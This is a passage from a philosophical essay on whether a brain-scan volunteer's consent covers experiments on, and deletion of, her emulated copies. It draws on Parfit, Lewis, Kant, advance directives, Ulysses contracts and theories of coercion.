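Parfit thinks that what we should care about in survival is a psychological relation he calls R. In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, he divides R into connectedness and continuity. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as the link between an experience and the memory of it, or between an intention and the act that carries it out. Continuity is an overlapping chain of such links, each strong enough. R can link one person to many successors, but nobody can be numerically identical to two different people. Parfit therefore counts a later person as me only if that person is R-related to me and nobody else is.

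By this test, copy 17 is not Ana, either one minute after the scan or three weeks later. Strictly, the woman who goes home is not Ana either, because the copies are also R-related to the earlier Ana. This would not trouble Parfit, who thinks that the question of who is who after a division is empty and that our choice of description has "no rational or moral significance". Similarly, when the French Socialist Party split in 1881, people could know everything that had happened without deciding which new party, if either, was the old one. Parfit considers it irrational to regard division as nearly as bad as death, because what matters is the person's relation to each successor, and that relation contains everything that ordinary survival does.

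How long a person and a replica live separately matters on Parfit's view, though it does not affect whether they are the same person. Parfit argues that it hardly matters if a dying man's life overlaps with his replica's for ten minutes. If they had lived separately for forty years, the man's relation to the replica would be much less good than ordinary survival. Copy 17's three-week run is far closer to ten minutes, and at the end of it the copy probably still has Ana's character and nearly all of her memories. But Ana will never remember its tests, and if it decides on the twelfth day to make peace with her brother, she will not act on that decision.

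A defender of the research might say that Ana simply has a second stream of consciousness for a while. Parfit describes an exam candidate who can divide his mind by raising an eyebrow. With fifteen minutes left, he divides it for ten minutes, tries a different calculation in each half, and reunites his mind to write out the better one. It is hard to believe that this involves three people, two of whom live for only ten minutes. Parfit even allows the dying man to say that he has one stream of consciousness on Earth and another on Mars. But the exam candidate is so plausibly one person because he has one body and soon reunites his mind, and neither is true of Ana and copy 17. Parfit also imagines the two products of a permanent division meeting years later and playing tennis without recognising each other. He thinks they cannot be a single person, given what we mean by "person".

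The rule against branching has another odd result. If the scan had killed Ana and the team had started only copy 17, copy 17 would have been Ana. It would have stopped being Ana when the team started copy 18. Bernard Williams objected that whether a future person is me should depend only on how that person is related to me, not on what happens to someone else. If identity decided which moral rule applied, the team could ensure that it was using Ana herself, rather than another person, by running only one copy. Parfit agreed that such a trivial fact should not make so much difference, and concluded that identity is not what matters.

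### Lewis: persons who shared a past

David Lewis tried to preserve the common-sense belief that identity is what matters. On his view, a person is a series of brief stages, and two persons can share stages as two roads can share a stretch of tarmac. When a person seems to split in two (fission), there were two persons all along, who shared every stage before the split. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, adds that a shared stage does the thinking for every person it belongs to, so it cannot want one thing for one person and something else for another.

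On this view, there were already 201 persons in Ana's chair before the scan, though Lewis would count them as one for everyday purposes. Copy 17 is not the woman who goes home, even one minute after the scan, but it has existed as long as she has and was among those who agreed to the experiment. Whether that agreement amounts to valid consent is a further question. Nobody in the chair could selfishly have hoped that someone else would be the one in the laboratory, because copy 17 would have had the same hope.

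Parfit objects that Lewis secures survival for the wrong person. If copy 17 wants to survive, Ana's long life gives it only the survival of someone with whom it used to share stages. Lewis replies that only plural desires are possible before a split. The weak desire is that at least one of us survives, and the strong desire is that all of us do. He thinks the weak desire captures what people ordinarily want. His example is a kind of insurance from a novel by Justin Leiber, in which a company periodically records your mind and plays the latest recording into a fresh body if you die in an accident. Anyone who would be content with that has mainly the weak desire, which Ana's going home satisfies. After the split, however, copy 17 can have an ordinary desire for its own survival, which Ana's survival does not satisfy.

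Parfit also objects that Lewis counts an ordinary person as two only because of what happens later. This is like claiming that East and West Germany were already different nations before 1945. If Ana's team had lost its funding the day after the scan and started no copies, only one person would have been in the chair.

### Branching identity and bodily views

Supporters of branching identity hold that each branch continues the original person. They argue that in cases like Parfit's transplant, each half of the brain would continue the person's consciousness if it alone survived, and that whether the other half also survives should not change this. They say the same about copies made without destroying the brain. An article published by Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, defends this view against the common belief that the old stream of consciousness stays in the brain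 while a new one begins in the computer.

If the woman at home and copy 17 are both the Ana who arrived for the scan, then copy 17 is the woman at home. The difficulty is that she can be asleep while copy 17 is taking a memory test. One reply is to appeal to continuity of consciousness instead of numerical identity. On this view, copy 17 continues the earlier Ana as fully as the woman at home does, even three weeks later. But the two become different selves as soon as their experiences differ, so they have already begun to separate one minute after the scan.

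Another reply is that "Ana" names a type, of which the woman at home and the copies are tokens, as a novel has many printed copies. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* uses the type/token distinction to allow identity to branch. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading a mind is possible only if a mind is an abstract object of this kind. On such a view, copy 17 is Ana on every day of its run. But a type cannot have a headache or refuse a test. The team tests and deletes a token, and if that token suffers, it is not helped by another token doing well elsewhere. Williams, who imagined many replicas of a woman called Mary Smith, expected the tokens to become more and more individual, and thought someone might love one of them despite her being a Mary Smith.

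Bodily views are much simpler to apply. On what Parfit calls the Physical Criterion, a later person is Ana only if enough of Ana's brain still exists and is now that person's brain. Copy 17 has none of Ana's brain, so it is a new individual whose life began at the scan. It has apparent memories of somebody else's life, and it is three weeks old when its run ends. The philosopher Eric Olson points out that the case for thinking an upload would be you rests on the widely held assumption that a person's continued existence consists in psychological continuity. Bodily theorists reject that assumption. They can still accept that copy 17 is a person, because their criterion is about which person it is.

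Parfit, Lewis, bodily theorists, and supporters of branching identity who rely on continuity of consciousness all distinguish copy 17 from the woman at home within the first minute. Only the type view counts them as the same person for three weeks, and it does so by treating Ana as something that nobody can hurt.

### Who is using whom

If copy 17 is someone else, both the team and Ana are using another person. Ana had the scan so that the research could go ahead, and she thought of the copies as a means to that end, which is enough to count as using them under Kleingeld's definition. In that case she has volunteered other people for an experiment, though she may not have seen it that way, because she may have expected to wake up as one of them.

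If copy 17 is Ana, this changes only the assessment of Ana's own conduct. Identity might affect whose agreement the researchers need, but they are still using someone other than themselves when they test the copy, so all the accounts of using others still apply to them. Someone who defends the research by insisting that the copies are Ana therefore still has to show that the researchers do not use her merely as a means, and also has to answer the new charge that Ana uses herself merely as a means.

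Parfit uses a duel between the two products of a division to show how much their description can matter. He asks whether, if the two together made up a third person and one killed the other, there would be two acts, "one murder and one suicide". He takes the question to show that it is better to regard them simply as two people.

### Kant's duties to oneself

Kant thought that people can wrong themselves. In the *Groundwork* passage reproduced in the Society of Apothecaries' *Kant on suicide* (2022), he argues that someone who plans to die to escape a painful situation uses a person merely as a means to keep their condition tolerable until the end of life.

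The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant on What We Owe to Ourselves* lists Kant's other examples. We may not mutilate our bodies for money or kill ourselves, even to save others. We must also avoid servility, which includes letting other people violate our rights. Selling oneself into slavery is a clear case, because it puts one's will at someone else's disposal.

If the copies are Ana, "slavery" describes what she has agreed to better than "suicide" does, since she also goes on living at home. For three weeks, people in the laboratory could do what they liked with her, and she could not leave. She could not defend her choice by saying that she ends up no worse off, because Kant held that duties to oneself have nothing to do with happiness, as *Kantian Duties to the Self, Explained and Defended* explains. Her good intentions might not help either, given what Kant says about dying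 to save others. But he was less certain than this suggests. The Ethics of Suicide Digital Archive's *Immanuel Kant* describes one of the hard cases he raised, that of Frederick the Great, who carried poison with him in war.

It is hard to see why breaking these duties should count as *using* oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of lying. Kant says that people who lie to others treat themselves merely as means, but it is difficult to say how. Consent and end sharing don't seem to explain it, because people who act on themselves normally consent to what they are doing and share its end. The Kant scholar Jennifer Uleman grants Kant's ban on treating persons as mere means but still wonders why it should rule out suicide, when so many people have thought that self-respect sometimes demands it.

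One possible answer is to divide the person into capacities. Someone who ends their life to escape pain sacrifices their capacity to reason for comfort, and so treats the more valuable part of themselves as a tool for the less valuable part. This works reasonably well for suicide but poorly for Ana, because she wants to help strangers and her capacity to reason is intact when she gets home.

Fahmy's duty-based account fits better. She applies it to duties owed to others, but we could extend it to duties that people owe themselves. This would also deal with an old puzzle about such duties, which is that I seem able to release myself from them whenever I like. I could not do so if my consent made no difference to the duty. But we would then need to know which duties people really owe themselves, and Kant's list is an unreliable guide. It includes duties not to accept favours and not to fall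 into poverty, and many of his arguments for it are based on what is natural instead of on respect for people's choices.

### The using self and the used self

Kleingeld sets self-use aside in her account. She says it needs separate treatment because we would first have to explain how the "using self" relates to the "used self", and in what sense people can give or deny consent to themselves. Copying seems to provide both selves. Ana is at home while copy 17 is in the laboratory, and the copy can refuse tests that Ana wants to continue.

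The woman who was scanned and copy 17 can easily disagree about the tests even one minute after the scan, when their minds are still almost exactly alike. By then she may know that she is free to leave, and copy 17 may know that it is running on a computer and that the team will delete it in three weeks. If the team asks both of them whether the tests should go ahead, only copy 17 is deciding about its own next three weeks.

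Disagreement alone doesn't prove that there are two people. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the fibres that join the two halves of the brain, and Parfit mentions one such patient whose left hand sometimes pushed his wife away when he embraced her. We could call that one person with a divided mind. When Parfit's exam candidate reunites his mind, he remembers both calculations and chooses between them. But nobody will remember both Ana's three weeks at home and copy 17's three weeks in the laboratory, so nobody will be able to look back on the arrangement as something she did to herself.

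Copying therefore gives Kleingeld's question an answer that does not suit defenders of the research. The used self is a person with everything that Kant's formula protects. *Suicide and Homicide*, an article on Kant's ethics, argues that acting on others is not equivalent to acting on ourselves, because we have a duty to respect the autonomy of others. In ordinary self-use only one will is involved, so the act cannot override anyone else's decision. Because Ana's decision can override copy 17's, the usual reason for judging self-use differently does not apply here, even if we call them the same person. Ana should need copy 17's agreement as much as she would need a stranger's.

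### The scan as a specimen

Before the team starts any copies, it has only the stored scan, a very large file that describes Ana's brain. The researchers might count the connections in it or compare her memory circuits with those of other volunteers. This is much like studying a tissue sample, because the file has no aims and cannot object.

Whether such work uses Ana at all is unsettled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether people who use cells or data derived from someone thereby use that person, and points out that if they do, the ban on mere use extends to biobanks and technology companies. Drawing on Kant, Kleingeld argues that using part of a body counts as using the person because the capacity to reason is inseparable from the rest of a human being. She compares this to using a computer by using one program on it. The argument is weaker for a stored blood sample, which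 has already left the body, and weaker still for a scan, which was never part of one. The scan also doesn't look like mutilation, because it removes nothing from Ana's head.

If studying the file uses anyone, it uses Ana, who understood the plan and agreed to it. The mere-means objection therefore has little force here, and deleting a scan that nobody has ever run would end no one's life. When the team runs the file, the data are the same, but there is now somebody who can suffer and refuse. A team that cited the rules for tissue samples to justify its tests on copy 17 would be treating permission to study a record of Ana's brain as permission to use the person who wakes up when the record runs.

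A middle option is to run only part of the scan, such as the visual areas. That could resemble growing cells from a sample, as long as the part is too small or limited to be a person. How much of a brain it takes to be a person is an open question, so a careful team would start with small parts.

The team might also save copy 17's state on the tenth day of its run and study the file without running it. This file would also be a specimen, but not only of Ana, because it would contain ten days of experiences she never had, including any private thoughts copy 17 had about her. If the team needs permission to read the file, Ana is not the right person to give it.

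## Whether the original's consent and aims carry over to the copy

Copy 17 remembers agreeing to the research what seems like a few minutes ago. Prior consent is the agreement an original gives, before the scan, to what researchers will do to the copies. Ana's prior consent is about as good as such consent could be, because she understood the plan and nobody deceived or pressured her.

Defenders of the research can make two arguments. The first is that Ana's consent also counts as copy 17's, because consent normally lasts over time. Doctors do not ask a patient to sign again every time she wakes up. The second is that copy 17 starts out wanting everything Ana wanted, including the success of the research, so the team is not using it for a purpose foreign to it. On accounts of mere use that depend on whether the one being used shares the user's ends, this might answer the mere-means objection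 even if Ana's consent does not carry over. Both arguments are strongest for the unedited copies.

### Binding one's later self

Medicine already lets patients leave instructions, called an advance directive, for a time when they can no longer make decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* sets out the usual order of priority. Doctors follow the directive if there is one. If there isn't, a surrogate tries to work out what the patient would have decided. If that is impossible, the surrogate goes by what would be good for the patient.

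Advance directives are for patients who cannot decide, and copy 17 can. A doctor does not consult the directive of a patient who is able to answer. Ana's agreement looks like an unusually good directive because copy 17 is much more like her than a patient with advanced dementia is like the person who signed the form. But a copy similar enough to Ana for her agreement to look like its own is also competent to give its own answer, so more careful paperwork would not solve the problem for defenders.

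Some philosophers think a person's earlier wishes can override her later ones. Suppose a woman who prides herself on her intellect writes that she does not want doctors to prolong her life if she develops dementia. She later develops it and enjoys gardening and music. Ronald Dworkin thought that her earlier wishes should prevail once she can no longer act from conviction or a sense of self. Agnieszka Jaworska replies that her present interests keep their authority as long as she still values things, even if she is too confused to act on her values. Seana Shiffrin requires only that she can make choices and exercise her will. Copy 17 meets even Dworkin's standard, the most demanding of the three, so none of these philosophers would let Ana's decision overrule the copy.

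Dworkin also assumes that the woman who wrote the directive and the patient are the same individual. If copy 17 is someone else, as most theories of identity imply, Ana's directive would "allow one person to usurp the affairs of another", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a clear violation of the rights of persons. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock make an exception for a successor who is no longer a person. They think the earlier person has "something like a property right" over such a successor, much as people may decide what happens to their corpses. On their view, Ana might have a say over an emulation of part of her brain, but not over copy 17.

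A Ulysses contract is closer to what Ana's team needs, because its purpose is to override a later refusal. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, describe the psychiatric version, in which someone who expects to refuse help during a manic or psychotic episode agrees beforehand to involuntary admission and treatment. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* notes that the patient cannot revoke such a contract in the circumstances they wrote it for.

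Of the three jurisdictions that Scholten and colleagues compare, only the Netherlands has specific legislation on these contracts. An independent physician must assess whether the patient has the capacity to write one, and the contract must state how long the treatment may last and when it must stop. Scholten and colleagues assume that clinicians may not override a refusal by someone who has capacity at the time. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* identifies this limit as the main difficulty in designing a workable contract, since clinicians want to step in early, when it may be unclear whether the patient's capacity is impaired.

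Some writers have proposed Ulysses contracts for people who receive pig organs in trials. Recipients would agree in advance never to withdraw from monitoring, because they might carry an animal virus that could spread to others. Denner (2026), in *Is There an Ethical Dilemma in Xenotransplantation?*, rejects the idea because recipients do not expect any period of impaired judgement. If they later refused, they would do so with clear heads. A refusal by copy 17 would also be clear-headed, and the copy has a strong reason to reconsider because it has just learned that it is the one in the laboratory.

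Ana might expect a copy to panic at this news and tell the team to ignore anything it says in the first hour. That seems a reasonable use of a Ulysses contract if panic clouds the copy's judgement, but the contract would only entitle the team to wait an hour and ask again. Ulysses contracts are also supposed to benefit the person who makes them. The crew unties Ulysses once the ship has passed the Sirens, and the psychiatric patient goes home with her savings and marriage intact. Copy 17 will never get to be glad that the team ignored it, because the team deletes it when the tests end.

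### Consenting on the copy's behalf

If copy 17 is a different person from Ana, perhaps she consented on its behalf, as a parent does for a child. She knows its values and fears better than any parent knows a child's, and a surrogate trying to predict its first decision could hardly find a better person to ask.

But parents decide for their children because young children cannot decide for themselves, and copy 17 has an adult's abilities from the moment it starts. Parents and guardians must also protect the interests of the person they decide for. A parent may let researchers measure a child's height every year, but may not volunteer a healthy child for an experiment that ends in the child's death. Ana would not meet this standard, since she agreed to the tests and the deletion for other people's benefit.

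A copy that is a person can give or refuse consent itself. Asking Ana for permission because the copy was made from her data makes sense for software that only imitates people, such as a chatbot trained on her letters, since there would be nobody else to ask. *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people* (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, 2026) treats such software as a tool and includes permission to use a person's information among the values in its framework.

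In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively propose that two beings with the same functions and conscious experience have the same moral status, however they came into existence. They also propose that nobody should put an AI to work without its informed consent if it can give it. By these principles, the team should ask copy 17 for its consent, just as it asked Ana. Bradley and Saad similarly say that their emulation, Emma, did not freely consent to her work, however eagerly the volunteers had offered their brain scans.

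Consent on the copy's behalf could plausibly cover the moments before the copy can answer. Nobody can ask a copy whether to start it, so if anyone can agree for it then, that person is probably Ana. Once the copy can speak, the team no longer has a reason to ask her instead.

### A promise the copy remembers making

Suppose Ana also promised the team she would see the experiment through. Some obligations seem to pass to a copy. If Ana had promised to keep the team's methods secret, copy 17 would be wrong to reveal them, even though the original Ana made the promise. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related instances of an AI might share rights and responsibilities, for example over a reputation or intellectual property. They compare this to holding people responsible for what they did years ago, and point out that two instances may be more alike than a person and their earlier self.

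A promise is awkward to share among 201 successors, though. If Ana owes her brother 201 euros, he surely can't collect the full amount from each of them. In the experiment, the 200 copies bear the whole burden of her promise, and the woman who goes home has nothing left to do.

But even if copy 17 fully inherits the promise, the team has no right to force the copy to keep it. Suppose a man promises his brother a kidney, then loses his nerve on the morning of the operation. He has broken his promise and his brother may never forgive him, but no surgeon may take the kidney. If copy 17 refuses the tests, the team may have a similar grievance but would still have no right to continue them.

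The team might instead point to its promise to Ana. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit describes a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates and wants the peasants to have the land. Fearing that wealth will corrupt him, he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He asks her to promise never to revoke it, even if he later begs her to, and to regard the man who begs as someone else. Years later he asks her to revoke it, and she refuses because she made her promise to the young man and only he could release her. Ana's team could similarly say that it promised Ana to finish the experiment and that copy 17 cannot release it from that promise.

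The wife's promise was about land, however, while the team's is about what it will do to a person. If the older husband is a different person from the young man, the young man had no right to decide what others may do to the older man. It is also unclear why the young man should be able to give away an inheritance that someone else will receive. Likewise, if copy 17 is someone else, Ana had no right to promise its life to the team, and the team could not gain a right to that life by promising her that it would use the copy.

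### The lottery argument

It may also have been unfair of Ana to volunteer her copies for the tests. She could reply that she expected to be one of the copies.

If Ana counts her 201 successors equally as her future, she has a 1 in 201 chance of being the woman who goes home and a 99.5 percent chance of being a research subject. She agrees anyway. She has no selfish reason to favour the woman who goes home, because she will probably be one of the subjects.

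If Ana sincerely thinks this way, the argument partly clears her of unfairness, because she asks the copies to put up with only what she expects to put up with herself. Her agreement is also some evidence of what copy 17 will say, since someone who was almost sure she would be a subject should not be too shocked to find that she is one. But the argument does not clear the researchers, who always knew they would not be subjects. Nor does it entitle Ana to choose for other people, even if she treats them as she treats herself, just as a man who bets his own savings on a horse may not bet his sister's as well, even at the same odds.

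The figure of 200 in 201 is disputed because it assumes that Ana will become exactly one of her successors and is equally likely to become any of them. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, observes that most of us think any future person must be either us or someone else. The lottery depends on that belief. Parfit came to think that what matters in survival can hold between one person and many successors. On that view, Ana isn't taking a chance, because she can be certain that 200 people related to her in the way that matters will be subjects and that one more will go home.

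In *Personal Identity, Substantial Change, and the Significance of Becoming*, Otsuka (2017) argues that it is rational to anticipate the experiences of someone produced by fission but not those of a replica. Ana's copies seem to be replicas, because they have no part of her brain. If Otsuka is right, Ana should expect to go home, and she was never at risk. She may have been brave to agree, but she would have been mistaken about who would bear the consequences.

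Lewis's view fits the lottery better because it implies that 201 people are in the chair before the scan and only one of them will go home. But no chance event decides which one. Philosophers also disagree about what such views imply for ethics. Jacob Ross argues that fission conflicts with basic everyday ethical beliefs even if nobody ceases to exist, and Noonan rejects his argument in *Fission, Self-Interest and Commonsense Ethics*.

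Even if all 201 successors count as Ana's future, they may not count equally. Bostrom and Shulman mention theories of how to reason from our own position as observers, some of which give certain moments of experience more weight than others. Ana might also weight her successors by how long they will live. If the woman who goes home has thirty years left, or about 11,000 days, and the copies have about 2,000 days between them, only about 15 percent of Ana's future would be in the laboratory. Or she might give less weight to a variant with altered values, because it is less like her. The risk she accepts depends heavily on these weights, and nobody has shown which are right.

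Even if the weights are equal, Ana's copies are in a different position from 201 unrelated volunteers who draw lots to decide which one of them goes home. The team could tell a volunteer who lost that they might have won, but it could not honestly tell copy 17 this, because there was no draw. Everyone knew beforehand that one woman would go home and that 200 copies would start on the team's computers. The odds described Ana's uncertainty about her own future, not a chance that copy 17 had of going home.

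This matters for contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, asks whether contractualists should compare people's prospects before an act or the outcomes afterwards. If only prospects count, the team can say that Ana accepted hers, but it can say the same about copy 17 only if copy 17 existed before the scan and had prospects to accept. Suikkanen objects that looking only at prospects gives moral weight to irrelevant information about personal identity, and copy 17's complaint should not depend on whether Lewis was right about who was in the chair. Looking only at outcomes also gives implausible results in some cases where society imposes risks on people. Suikkanen therefore counts both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they have to live with. On that approach,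 the harm copy 17 suffers counts against the research even if Ana's odds were fair.

Accepting a risk is also different from consenting to what happens afterwards. A patient who accepts a 1 percent risk of nerve damage from an operation has not permitted the surgeon to damage the nerve on purpose. If one of the 201 unrelated volunteers loses the draw, he can't complain that it was unfair, but the researchers still need his agreement when the tests begin. If he refuses, he is in the same position as the man who promised his brother a kidney.

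The team could try to get round this by asking after the scan. It could start the copies in a virtual room exactly like the one where Ana is waiting. Before any of the 201 knew where she was, the team would ask each whether she agreed to the tests if she turned out to be a copy. If copy 17 said yes, the answer would be its own and not Ana's. But the team would be hiding from copy 17 that it is a copy, which is the fact that matters most to its decision, so on Kleingeld's account the consent would not be genuine. The team would have to tell copy 17 where it was and ask again.

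### Aims that survive copying and aims that do not

Copy 17 may still want the research to succeed. Suppose Ana volunteered because her mother has dementia, and she hopes memory research will help doctors find a cure. Copy 17 has the same hope, and a cure would fulfil it for both of them. Bostrom and Shulman call goals like this non-indexical. An indexical word, such as "I", "here" or "tomorrow", refers to different things depending on who uses it, where or when. If an AI has only non-indexical goals, copying it produces agents who all want the same things.

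Ana also has aims that refer to herself, such as seeing her daughter again on Saturday. Copy 17 wakes up thinking "I want to see my daughter again", just as Ana did, but now "I" refers to copy 17. Its wish is not fulfilled when Ana sees her daughter. Before the scan, Ana could help the research and still expect to see her daughter. Copy 17 cannot do both if the tests go ahead as planned, because it will stay in the laboratory until the team deletes it. Its aims have not changed, but they come into conflict once it learns which of the 201 it is.

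This creates a problem for the claim that copy 17 shares the team's end. On the practical-irrationality reading, sharing that end depends on copy 17's willingness to give up the plans that the research defeats, and a parent could easily refuse to give up seeing her child again. Copy 17 can keep hoping for a cure without sharing the team's more immediate aim, which is to test copy 17 and then delete it. Even if it shared that aim, most of the consent accounts would require the team to ask for its consent. Similarly, a charity may not force people to work for it just because they share its aim of famine relief.

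Not all self-referring aims count against the research. If Ana wants to do something for people like her mother, copy 17 may be better placed to do it than the original. If she wants her daughter to grow up with a mother, the original can fulfil that wish, and copy 17 might take comfort from that.

Dworkin distinguishes experiential interests, which are interests in having good experiences, from critical interests, which are interests in the success of what we care about, whether or not we experience it. His examples of critical interests include a parent's interest in a child's prosperity and a sailor's interest in preserving a wooden boat. Other people can look after the boat for the sailor's sake even after he dies. The woman at home can look after many of copy 17's critical interests in the same way. But she can't enjoy Saturday on its behalf, or fulfill any wish it has to bring up its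 daughter itself.

The team could look for volunteers with few self-referring aims, perhaps someone with no close family who cares only about relieving suffering and whose copies would gladly give up everything else for the research. On the practical-irrationality reading, those copies could share the team's end. But such a person would be difficult to identify before the scan. An original who expects to go home does not have to choose between the research and the rest of her life, so her agreement is weak evidence of what she would give up if she had to. Bostrom and Shulman also warn that if there is demand for compliant workers, one unusually compliant individual could copy itself until its copies formed an enormous exploited underclass. Even a copy that starts out willing may find a new reason to live during its three weeks, such as a friendship with another copy.

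### Jonas on identifying with the research

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that subjects should identify with the research, not merely consent to it. According to Humanum Review's *Treating the Body as a Thing*, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences invited him in 1968 to speak about experiments on human beings, although he did not know the topic well. His essay, *Philosophical Reflections on Experimenting with Human Subjects*, appeared the following year.

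The President's Council on Bioethics' *Sixth Meeting* (2002), the transcript of a discussion by advisers to the US president, quotes Jonas's main complaint. Jonas thought that people become means in all kinds of social situations, but that being an experimental subject is worse because the person becomes "a passive thing merely to be acted on". A soldier is also a means to other people's ends, but he acts and understands what he is doing, while a subject may only be a sample. This accurately describes copy 17, who is in the comparison group as an example of Ana's unedited mind.

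Jonas did not think consent was enough. He thought even a request for volunteers was partly a form of conscription, because doctors have moral authority and patients want to please the people they depend on. He wanted researchers to recruit scientists first, because scientists would have the strongest motives and the best understanding, and could make the experiment part of their life's work. Researchers would turn later to people less able to identify with the research. Gilbert Meilaender, a member of the Council, said the usual practice was almost the reverse, because "nobody is handier than the desperate man" and researchers are tempted to use whoever is available.

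By Jonas's standard, a copy of one of the researchers might seem the ideal subject. Suppose Ines, who leads the team, has herself scanned. Her copy remembers designing the experiment and is as committed to the research as she is, so no outside volunteer could match its knowledge or commitment.

But Jonas wanted scientists to recruit themselves, and Ines doesn't quite do that, since she goes home and publishes the results while her copy undergoes the tests. Paul McHugh, another Council member, gave two examples from Johns Hopkins. Jesse Lazear died as a subject in Walter Reed's yellow fever experiments, and the surgeon William Halsted became addicted to cocaine after testing it on himself as an anaesthetic. Both men suffered the consequences of their own decisions. But Halsted also experimented on colleagues, and several of his young friends died. The copy's position is more like theirs than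 Halsted's, and Ines can obtain a copy even more easily than Halsted could recruit colleagues.

Fethe, in *Beyond voluntary consent*, objects to Jonas's preference for committed subjects, arguing that commitment adds little to free and informed consent and may even weaken it. This could happen with a copy of Ines. To refuse, the copy would have to obstruct the project it remembers devoting its career to, in front of colleagues it remembers recruiting. A copy that cared less about the project might find it easier to say no.

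Jonas's complaint about passivity also suggests a better way to treat such a copy. Ines's copy could help run the experiment by choosing the tests, studying its own results and changing the plan when a test turned out to be useless. It would then be a researcher as well as a subject, but only if the team acted on its decisions, including a decision to stop.

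## What the copy's own consent would require

Suppose the team asks each copy for consent instead of relying on Ana's form. A few minutes after copy 17 starts, someone describes the three weeks of tests and the deletion at the end, and asks whether it will take part. Copy 17 is competent to answer, but whether a yes would count as consent depends on what it knows, what would happen if it said no, and whether it could later change its mind.

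### Knowing what it is agreeing to

*The Nuremberg Code*, written after the trial of Nazi doctors who had experimented on prisoners, requires researchers to tell subjects an experiment's nature, duration, purpose and methods, and its possible effects on their health. Kleingeld gives a similar list for consent in general and adds that both sides must understand the agreement in the same way. Copy 17 remembers the team explaining nearly all of this to Ana. But it has no memory of being a copy, and until it learns that it is one, it will take every sentence about "the copies" to be about somebody else.

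Copy 17 also cannot check what the team tells it. A volunteer in an ordinary trial can ring her sister or show the consent form to a lawyer. Everything copy 17 sees and hears reaches it through the team's computers, so a false promise to archive it would sound the same as a true one. A conversation with Ana would help if someone outside the team ran the connection.

The shortest runs in the experiment last six hours, which is little time to take in such news and decide what to do about it. Fast hardware would help, because a copy running at ten times human speed could have a full day to think while the researchers waited less than two and a half hours.

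The team has a scientific reason to tell the copies less. A copy that expects deletion in three weeks may do badly on a memory test because it is thinking about its daughter, and the team wants to know how well an unedited Ana remembers. Telling every copy the same thing would keep the comparison between edited and unedited copies fairly sound, but an edit that only made copies calmer might look like one that improved their memory. Researchers would have to accept these problems, because a copy that does not know about the deletion has not agreed to it.

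*The Nuremberg Code* makes everyone who starts, directs or takes part in an experiment personally responsible for the quality of the subject's consent, and they may not delegate this duty. An engineer who started copy 17 could not meet it just by having a script read out the consent form.

### "Take part or be deleted now"

Now suppose the team tells copy 17 everything, and adds that it immediately deletes any copy that refuses. Copy 17 says yes.

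Kiener's *Coercion* defines a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off if they do not comply, and an offer as a proposal to make them better off if they do. To tell whether the team has made a threat or an offer, we need a baseline, a course of events to compare the proposal with. Robert Nozick distinguished a statistical baseline, which is what would normally happen, from a moral baseline, which is what morality requires.

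Suppose this team normally deletes any copy it has no use for. Against that statistical baseline, it is offering copy 17 three more weeks of life in exchange for some tests. The moral baseline depends instead on what the team owes to a person it has started running. If the team ought not to delete copy 17 for refusing, then by that baseline it is making a threat.

Nozick gives a similar example. A slave owner beats a slave every morning for no reason. One day he says that he will not beat the slave tomorrow if the slave does a task. This is an offer if the baseline is what the owner usually does, but a threat if the baseline is what he should do, since nobody should beat the slave or own him. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient prefers, so he concluded that the owner threatens the slave. Copy 17 would presumably also prefer a baseline in which it could say no and survive.

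Critics object to letting the recipient's preferences determine whether a proposal is a threat, because two copies could hear the same words and only the one that wanted to live would have been threatened. The statistical baseline is worse, because a laboratory could turn its threats into offers just by carrying them out often enough. The moral baseline seems right for research, although it requires us to say what the team owes its copies. Kant thought that because parents bring a child into the world without its consent, they owe it care and may not destroy it as if it were their property. A team that starts a copy is in much the same position. The team may not have to provide processors for copy 17 indefinitely, but that is a reason to stop running the copy if it refuses, not to erase it as the team threatens to do.

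Even if the proposal is an offer, it may be coercive. Kiener reports David Zimmerman's view that an offer is coercive if the person making it also keeps the recipient from something better, as when an employer offers badly paid work and prevents the worker from looking elsewhere. The team likewise keeps copy 17 on its own machines when it could let the copy run elsewhere. Joel Feinberg thought an offer could be coercive even without this condition. In his example, a millionaire offers to pay for a child's life-saving treatment if the child's mother sleeps with him. The millionaire uses an illness he did not cause to leave her no acceptable alternative.

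The danger that makes copy 17 agree comes from the people asking for consent. This distinguishes copy 17 from a desperate patient, a comparison the team might make. *Distinguishing appropriate from inappropriate conditions on research participation* considers someone with a serious condition and no existing treatment, who accepts a trial's unwelcome conditions because she has no other hope of care. It argues that choices in unwelcome circumstances can still be voluntary. That seems right about the patient, but her researchers did not give her the disease, and refusing would leave her no worse off than before they asked.

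The philosopher Alan Wertheimer's test for coercion leads to the same conclusion. A proposal is coercive if it would leave the person worse off than they would otherwise be, and they have no reasonable alternative to complying. *Payment in challenge studies* applies this test to research volunteers and finds that payment does not coerce them, because they can still turn it down. A copy that would be deleted for refusing has no reasonable alternative to complying.

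Copy 17 might have agreed without the threat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a salesman who threatens to tell everyone that his office manager is a lesbian unless she gives him the latest sales leads. She thinks he is making a bad joke. Nearly everyone in the office already knows, and company policy entitles him to the leads, so she hands them over. Her consent is voluntary, but he has no good reason to believe that it is. Copy 17 might likewise agree out of enthusiasm for the research and hardly notice the threat. But having made the threat, the team could not know that copy 17 was willing, because a frightened copy would give the same answer.

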